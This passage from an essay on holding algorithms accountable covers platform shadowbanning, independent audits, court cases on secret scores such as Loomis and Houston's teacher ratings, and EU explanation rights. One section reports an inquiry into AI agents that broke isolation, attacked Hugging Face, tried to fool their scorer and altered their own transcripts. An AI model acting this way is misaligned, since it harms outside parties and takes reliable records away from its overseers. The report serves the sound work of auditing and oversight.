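*Platform gaslighting* (2025) argues that platforms inflict epistemic injustice when their staff and automated processes dismiss users' experiences. Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice is narrower because it requires prejudice against the speaker. A company that sends everyone the same useless reply treats its users badly, but it need not be prejudiced against any of them. The charge would be stronger if its staff believed a lawyer and ignored an identical complaint from a pole dancer. The same question arises about the sub-postmasters, whom the Post Office could have disbelieved because of prejudice against them or undue faith in Horizon.

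Her other idea fits shadowbanning rather well. A photographer who has never heard of hidden restrictions may decide that her pictures have got worse. The word "shadowban" gives her another possible explanation and a way to find people with the same problem. If a platform then insists on the definition from 2001, it won't accept the word as a description of her experience.

Standpoint theory holds that people with less power can understand some things better than those above them. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women who worked in white households and saw sides of those families that other outsiders never did. In most versions of the theory, people gain this advantage by reflecting together on their position, so having been wronged is not enough by itself. Donna Haraway, whose work on "situated knowledges" is one of the theory's main sources, warned that views from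 below also need critical examination.

In the lending example too, residents of the postcode who shared their experiences might be the first to learn that the lender had refused a well-paid neighbour, which is the evidence missing from the lender's past records. But living there gives them no special knowledge of other possible causes, such as old debts.

### Popular theories and correct ones

From about 2011, many small business owners believed that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. They had turned down a sales call and then watched the reviews disappear. Other people on Yelp's forums suggested that its filter was hiding reviews by accounts that looked fake, such as those with no photograph and few friends. Shen and colleagues report that the owners' lawsuits failed and that nobody proved the bias.

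Owners who refused to advertise and lost no reviews had little reason to post about it. To test the theory, someone would have had to compare them with owners who bought advertising, some of whom presumably lost reviews. Yelp had the records to make this comparison, but the owners did not.

Booking.com guests had a better test. Some gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question, expecting a score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. Anyone could repeat this, and Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1. Even so, the guests couldn't tell whether the company meant to flatter bad hotels or had just designed the scale poorly. The Yelp theory got far more publicity than the Booking.com one, so a theory's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is true.

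Samuel Mayworm, who studied marginalised users' beliefs about shadowbanning, advises platforms to validate these users' experiences rather than deny suppressing content (University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*). This is good advice if it means confirming what the records show. A platform can confirm that a user's view count fell by half, and say whether it restricted her, without endorsing her theory that hashtags caused the drop.

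Cotter (2024) returned to the problem in a conference paper, *Epistemic-Democratic Tension in The Bottom-Up Governance of Algorithms*, which describes a conflict between leaving decisions about algorithms to experts and including the people affected. She argues that experts tend to come from elite groups and can miss serious problems, so public bodies should accept everyday people as authorities on what algorithms mean "to and for them". She gives particular weight to marginalised groups, who often bear the worst effects. She also says that some knowledge about algorithms is not universal and doesn't need to be.

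This is persuasive about consequences, but not about causes. The photographer knows better than any engineer what losing half her audience does to her business, and a pole dancer may reasonably judge a rule about "inappropriate" pictures differently from the person who wrote it. But whether Yelp penalised businesses that refused to advertise has the same answer for the owner and the engineer. Cotter doesn't claim otherwise, and she leaves open how to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

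The cropping dispute suggests one way to do it. Users decided what was worth investigating and why it mattered, researchers with access to the model measured how large the problem was, and the remedy restored the choice users had objected to losing. But this depended on Twitter being willing to run the study and publish results that embarrassed it.

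## Access to evidence and the independence of investigators

Twitter's researchers could measure which parts of an image the cropping model tended to keep because they worked for the company that owned it. Outside investigators usually depend on a company for their evidence, so even before they choose a method, the company can influence their conclusions.

Suppose the lender has refused 300 residents of the postcode this year, 200 of them low earners and 100 well paid. It invites an investigator to find out why, but gives her only the 200 files that match a search for the words "low income". Those files all fit the income rule, and she doesn't see the 100 refusals that would disprove it. She could apply any of the methods described so far honestly and correctly and still get the wrong answer.

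Choosing the files is one of at least six ways a company can control an inquiry:

- scope, meaning which events and questions the investigator may study
- data selection, meaning which records she gets
- time, meaning how long she can work on them
- payment, meaning who bears the cost and what the investigator receives
- redaction, meaning what she may publish
- future access, meaning whether the company will let her in again

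An investigator can be free of one control and still be limited by another. For example, an unpaid professor with a year to study those 200 files would still make the same mistake.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had done this until about a week later.

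OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the exercises, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early news reports had said that the agents were after the answers.

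OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, and the transcripts support this. The dates were therefore reasonable for a study of that attack, but less suitable for finding out how far the agents had gone, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

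The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing the problem.

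This choice of questions affects which explanation readers take from the report. The investigators answered OpenAI's question by saying that an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and that agents with an impossible task look for ways to cheat. That is probably right. But training may also have made these agents unusually willing to cheat, and the inquiry could not examine how much it contributed. The report therefore explains how the exercises led to cheating without a comparable explanation of the role of training.

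### How the missing transcripts came to light

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To check how much this search had missed, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them.

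Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, but when OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, it could trace only a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler search for every agent that had accessed the message board, and shared 1,196 transcripts. When the investigators repeated their test, they could trace 99 of 100 messages to the agent responsible. The agents had altered some of the transcripts, so the investigators also had to check the record itself.

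This test is useful well beyond OpenAI because it let outsiders measure a gap in evidence that somebody else had selected. The investigator at the lender could take a random sample of refusal letters and check how many of the applicants appear in her 200 files. The letters would need to come from a source that the lender hadn't filtered in the same way. At OpenAI, the message board was that source, although OpenAI had supplied it too.

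The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without the model, the investigators could not use resampling, the method that had overturned Anthropic's first account of its own incidents. They could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't change a detail and rerun the model to see whether it would still join.

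The investigators' account of the agents' motives depends heavily on chains of thought. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The figure is good evidence of what the agents wrote, but weaker evidence of what caused them to act.

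### Six days, free computing and a right to redact

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so nobody could have read them all in that time. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also made up about 5% of the attackers.

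These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. The investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

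METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits to use OpenAI's models, and it estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth. This was not income in the ordinary sense, because they spent the credits on the investigation, but it meant that OpenAI decided how much analysis they could do. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. They could not have searched the larger set of transcripts so quickly without that increase.

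OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30, and the published report paraphrases many of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model had been trained and used. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but the statement is more useful than none, because the investigators could have left it out if they had disagreed with it.

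The company also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclose a conflict of interest in a footnote. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected some of their judgements during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

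Before starting this investigation, METR had set out what a thorough one would require. The table compares those requirements, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the investigators got.

| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
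| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

### Whether the inquiry was independent

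In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that the company may have limited an independent audit. The office cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed access to only one week of data. Other critics objected to calling the audit's report independent, because OpenAI could remove what it didn't want published and could decline to invite the investigators again.

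In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a broader case against relying on METR, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the companies, and has no authority that a company can't withdraw. The post is about Anthropic, but most of it applies equally to OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules that apply to accountants.

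METR answers that it is funded by donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest, and discloses any conflict it can't remove. The investigators also defended OpenAI's conduct, saying that its staff were forthcoming, that it shared broader data when asked, and that it brought them in while its own investigation was still going on. Much of the critics' evidence comes from the report itself, which lists the excluded questions, the limits on quotation and the investigators' own conflict of interest. An organisation that wanted to protect OpenAI would have had little reason to publish these details.

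The investigators still had a conflict of interest after disclosing it. They were free to reach unwelcome conclusions and did so, finding, for example, that agents knew the attack was outside their task and usually joined anyway. But they couldn't choose the questions, and they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't support OpenAI's claims about those safeguards or that response.

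The two reports published that day also confirm each other less strongly than two separate investigations would. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, and the outside assessors had relied on data that OpenAI supplied.

One of the three investigators later argued for relying less on anyone's standing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor who announces only that a company has passed is asking the public to trust a judgement it can't examine. Publishing the evidence would let other people test that judgement. This is a good argument, but a company can reply that some evidence would help attackers or competitors, and somebody then has to decide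 which redactions are justified.

### Meta and the 2020 US election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had agreed to better terms when it worked with academics to study how its platforms affected the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics, who took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the research. They registered their plans before the analysis, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result, and they had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds but could not block a paper because it disliked the findings.

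Meta decided whether there would be a study at all, and it still controlled the raw data. Its employees ran much of the analysis, and the academics often had to learn from them what the company's records contained before they could ask for a dataset. Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In 2023 he wrote in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project, whose arrangement he called "independence by permission", was not a model for future collaborations.

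In one of the experiments, the researchers gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first for three months from late September 2020, while others kept the usual algorithm-ranked feed. The newest-first feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation. Many readers took this as evidence that the ranking algorithm was not to blame for polarisation.

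In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. They estimated that the share of untrustworthy news users saw in their feeds had fallen by about a quarter. If so, the algorithm was showing people who kept it less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the experiment, and the comparison may have made it look better than it normally was.

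The original researchers stood by their results. Their experiment is still a sound comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn, because users were assigned to them at random. The criticism affects what anyone can conclude about the algorithm at other times. An outside auditor querying a system also has to assume that it stays in its normal state, but can test it again the next month. The academics could not repeat their experiment in an ordinary year without Meta's agreement, and more data from 2020 would not have answered the criticism.

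### Access by right in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act replaces some of this permission with legal duties. X broke this law when it restricted Danny Mekić's account without giving reasons. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and Article 40 gives researchers a way to obtain data.

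The platform must give the Article 37 auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. It can withhold confidential material from the public version of the audit report, but must send the full version to the regulators.

The platform still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act's rules are meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules resemble those for financial auditors and have the same weakness, which is that a firm may hope to be hired again the next year.

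The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. They assess whether a platform met its obligations under the Act, which is a narrower question than how its algorithms affect people. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so the reports were least informative on some of the most disputed issues.

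Article 40 lets researchers choose their own questions, as long as they concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. For data that isn't public, a researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that the data will be secure, and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

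Platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold, which helps applicants to some extent in knowing what to ask for. This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide on an application, so someone who applied on the first day might have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and longer for any data. Applicants have therefore had little time to finish studies using this route.

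Researchers don't need the regulator's approval to access public data, such as posts anyone can read, but this older right has been hard to use. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. On 5 December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, in its first decision that a platform had failed to comply with the Act. X's terms prohibited researchers from collecting public data with automated tools, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The rest of the fine concerned the blue checkmarks X sold and its poor archive of advertisements.

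The decision came two years after the Commission opened the case in December 2023, and X has since challenged it at the EU's General Court. By then, the legal right would have been of little use to a researcher who wanted to study posts from a particular election. Individuals can also go to court for evidence, as Mekić did. But the right still changes who has to justify themselves. Meta could have declined to study the 2020 election without giving a reason, whereas a platform that refuses a valid request under Article 40 has to give one that a regulator will accept.

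### Outside auditors for American AI companies

The United States has no comparable right of access to the records of AI companies. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

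A company that promises to hire an auditor still keeps most of the six controls. The promise alone doesn't settle which records the auditor can demand, whether the auditor can publish a finding over the company's objection, or what happens if the company ends the contract. So far, the clearest evidence of auditors' powers comes from arrangements that individual companies have announced.

METR will publish the results of the risk assessments it makes with its employee-like access to Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators need to be expert and independent, which includes not holding shares in the company they evaluate. It uses outside evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, and it wants them to see the confidential material and report their conclusions. This could remove the problem investigators had at OpenAI, where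 they had to know what to request. It doesn't resolve Cotra's objection, because the public would still depend on the evaluators' judgement about material it couldn't see.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and the AI safety company Apollo Research, and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and accepts that the agreements may well satisfy the Accord. But he argues that they fall short of a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. If Mowshowitz is right on both points, a company can honour the Accord while giving its auditors much less access than its employees have.

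Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Both read internal records and talk to staff, but Gyges objects that their authority comes from different sources. A bank supervisor's power comes from the state, so the bank can't send the supervisor away for asking about a period it doesn't want examined, whereas METR depends on Anthropic itself for its access to the company.

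## Binding accounts from courts and regulators

A private evaluator can see only what a company lets it see, but a court or regulator can order the company to hand over evidence and then decide what the company must do. Courts can also decide a case without finding out how a system works, because legal procedures determine which side loses when nobody can show how it works.

### From a complaint to a ruling

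Suppose the well-paid resident of the postcode sues the lender that refused her. She first needs standing, meaning enough at stake for the law to let her bring the case. A court would probably turn away a neighbour who had never applied for a loan. The two sides then hand over relevant evidence, a step called disclosure. She asks for the lender's code, and the lender replies that it has replaced the software and deleted the old version. The lender also suggests that a fraud check may have blocked her application.

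If the remaining evidence fits the postcode rule and the fraud check equally well, the judge has to rule against whichever side has the burden of proof. The applicant loses if she has to prove that the lender used her postcode, but wins if the lender has to prove that it didn't. The judge knows the same amount about the software in both cases.

The standard of proof is how sure the judge must be. Suppose a former employee's testimony persuades the judge that there is a 70% chance the postcode was the reason. That is enough in an ordinary civil case, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not, but it might not meet the stricter American standard of "clear and convincing evidence". A court may assume that evidence a party wrongly destroyed would have hurt that party. The English presumption that computers work tends to help whoever relies on the computer.

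A judge who can't read code needs expert witnesses, chosen by the parties or by the court. The judge then gives reasons for the decision, and the loser can appeal, though appeal judges often examine questions of law more closely than findings of fact. Once the appeals are over, the decision normally binds the parties even if researchers later show that the court misunderstood the software.

### A secret score in a criminal sentence

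Eric Loomis challenged COMPAS, the reoffending score at the centre of ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores in the high-risk range on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

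The trial judge ruled out probation. He cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that he couldn't check his score because Northpointe kept the formula secret. He relied on an earlier case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected the comparison. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, so he could dispute the scores. He could also check the 21 questions and answers attached to it, including how many times police had arrested him.

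This let Loomis correct a wrong answer, but he could not find out whether the formula gave too much weight to a correct one. The court relied on Northpointe's guide for practitioners to describe the formula's inputs. When researchers later relied on an equation in such a guide, company representatives told them it was not a full technical account.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account by treating being male as a risk factor. The state said the formula only compared each man's result with those of other men. The court didn't establish which account was true. It held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on his sex in choosing the sentence. Because Loomis bore the burden of proof, the court could reject his claim without learning how the formula worked.

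The court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret
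- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet checked the scores against a Wisconsin population
- COMPAS was developed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but not how much to discount a particular score. According to its subtitle, *Algorithmic Injustice* is about how the court failed to protect due process rights.

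Loomis's own sentence stood largely because the trial judge later said he would have imposed exactly the same one without the score. That may be true, but nobody can test it by rerunning his decision without the score, the way researchers can rerun an AI agent with one detail removed.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) records a 7–0 decision with two concurring opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason. She wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get." Northpointe had a financial interest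 in the result, but she pointed out that the court could have allowed for that.

### The Houston teachers

A year later, a federal court in Texas treated a secret score differently. Houston's school district had rated teachers with software from SAS, which compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. SAS divided the difference by its standard error and sorted teachers into five categories. Teachers below −2 were in the lowest category, so a teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the gap between them was meaningless.

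The district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not show its code to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores. Nine teachers and their union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that the teachers could sue before the district dismissed them. They wanted an order to stop the practice rather than money, so a realistic threat to their jobs was enough.

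The court then asked whether a teacher could check that the district had calculated her score correctly by SAS's own method, and the district conceded that she could not. Even the teachers' expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, had failed to reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's data could also change everyone else's results, so nobody could verify one score without the data behind all of them.

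The judge followed an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. The judge reasoned that the teachers should likewise have been able to check their scores. The district objected that the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that the remedy was to overturn the district's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

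The teachers' victory was only partial. The judge allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial but rejected their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The judge wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if that meant raising test results.

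The trial never took place. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the agreement would end dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. No court had found that any teacher's score was wrong.

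| | Loomis | Houston teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew the formula | Northpointe | SAS |
| What the person could check | His answers and criminal record | A list of her students and her share of their teaching |
| How much the score counted | The judge said it made no difference to the sentence | The district treated a low score as grounds for ending a contract |
| What the court decided | The sentence could stand | The claim could go to trial |

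The Houston teachers had a better claim to check their scores than the defendant in Loomis, even though he faced prison. The Texas judge cited Loomis as a case about a score that did not determine the outcome, and that distinction is the best way to reconcile the two cases. A person has a stronger claim to check a score the more it counts against her, but somebody has to establish how much it counted. Houston's written policies and dismissal letters showed this, whereas in Wisconsin the main evidence was the judge's word. The stage of the case also helped the teachers, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a claim before trial has to view the evidence in the claimant's favour.

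### When a score is a decision

In Europe, whether the law treats a score as a decision in itself can depend on how much weight the score carries. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

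A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that lenders made the decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

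The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain the logic on the grounds that it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain logic it didn't know. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law met that condition.

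The judgment also affects the burden of proof. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, so a gap in its evidence can count against it. The CJEU also held that courts can review the Hesse authority's decision in full, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that they should check only whether the authority had dealt with the complaint properly.

The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use SCHUFA scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not investigate this itself. According to that description, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Another agency could accept the ruling and still argue that the lenders it supplies treat a score as one factor among many. Someone challenging that agency would need evidence of how those lenders use its scores.

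The same argument applies to other software that prepares decisions for people. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on what the ruling meant for AI (summarised in DataGuidance's *Hamburg*). The commissioner noted that AI systems, like credit agencies, often produce the basis for a decision that somebody else makes. In 2025 the commissioner's office fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why its software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit.

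### What explanation a company owes

An Austrian woman known as CK had already won the right to an explanation when her case reached the CJEU. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet appealed, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled that the company had broken the law.

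That decision was final, but CK still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. She went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The company would also have to supply scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. She had reason to want a check, because the information the company had given her showed very good credit.

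In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman whose data a company had used was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to it. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can challenge the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

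The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation unrelated to the calculation. But a true counterfactual explanation can still be selective, because the company chooses which one to send. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object more broadly to laws that require explanations. They argue that the usual methods produce an after-the-fact rationale that may not be the real reason for a decision, and that lawmakers should consider models simple enough to read, even if they are somewhat less accurate. For a credit score built from a few factors, the loss of accuracy may be small.

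If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. The CJEU did not hold that she must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The Amsterdam appeal judges did this kind of weighing in Mekić's case in 2026, when they read X's unredacted notes.

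A judge who can read the formula may still not understand it. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Deeks argues that judges should demand explanations and decide case by case what makes one adequate, which would give developers a reason to build systems that can provide them. The case-by-case approach suits the law because a sentencing judge and a refused borrower need different explanations. But it depends on people bringing cases and on judges asking for help, and the judges in *Loomis* turned away the company that could have answered their questions.

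### Explanations and records under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

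A lender could comply by telling the resident that its model produced a score, that an employee considered it, and that her debts were the main reason for the refusal. This would tell her more than a bare refusal, but she would not receive the records she would need to check whether the explanation was true.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which regulators can ask to see. It covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, the training data, and the test results. If the provider explains the general logic with a circuit, regulators should bear in mind that competent analysts can get conflicting circuits from the same model.

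An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed these documentation duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. It also lets more medium-sized companies submit simplified documentation. Article 86 depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so a refused borrower can't rely on it before December 2027 either. Until then, the GDPR is the more useful law for someone like CK.

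### New York's Apple Card inquiry

Regulators can examine a whole population of decisions, which a single claimant rarely can. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that his Apple Card had a credit limit twenty times as high as his wife's. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, report that the couple filed joint tax returns and that her credit score was higher. When the couple asked about the difference, an Apple representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, said it did not base decisions on factors such as gender.

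Other customers made similar complaints, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry. It collected thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. The data ran from the card's launch to the first allegations, so the bank couldn't have improved the figures by changing its decisions after people complained.

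The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. The department accepted that factors such as income, debt, credit scores and missed payments explained the decisions people had complained about. Many spouses had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each person separately. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

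This is much better evidence about the card than a few striking pairs of spouses. But a comparison of similar applicants depends on what counts as similar. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $10,000 to people with a long credit history and $2,000 to everyone else. If 80% of men and 50% of women have a long history, the average limit is $8,400 for men and $6,000 for women. An examiner who compares only people with equal histories will find no gap. That shows the bank treats women and men with the same history alike, but it doesn't settle whether the bank should rely so heavily on history if many women lack a long one because the family's accounts were in their husbands' names.

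The department said that the laws on lending discrimination and the use of credit scores needed modernising. Outsiders still can't check why the Hanssons' limits differed so much, because the bank's model and the applicants' records are confidential. Kim and Routledge think that a customer in Ms Hansson's position is owed more than a general assurance. They argue that people who agree to let a company use their data can't foresee every use, so their consent depends on trust, which the company earns partly by being ready to explain itself afterwards.

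### A right to test the system

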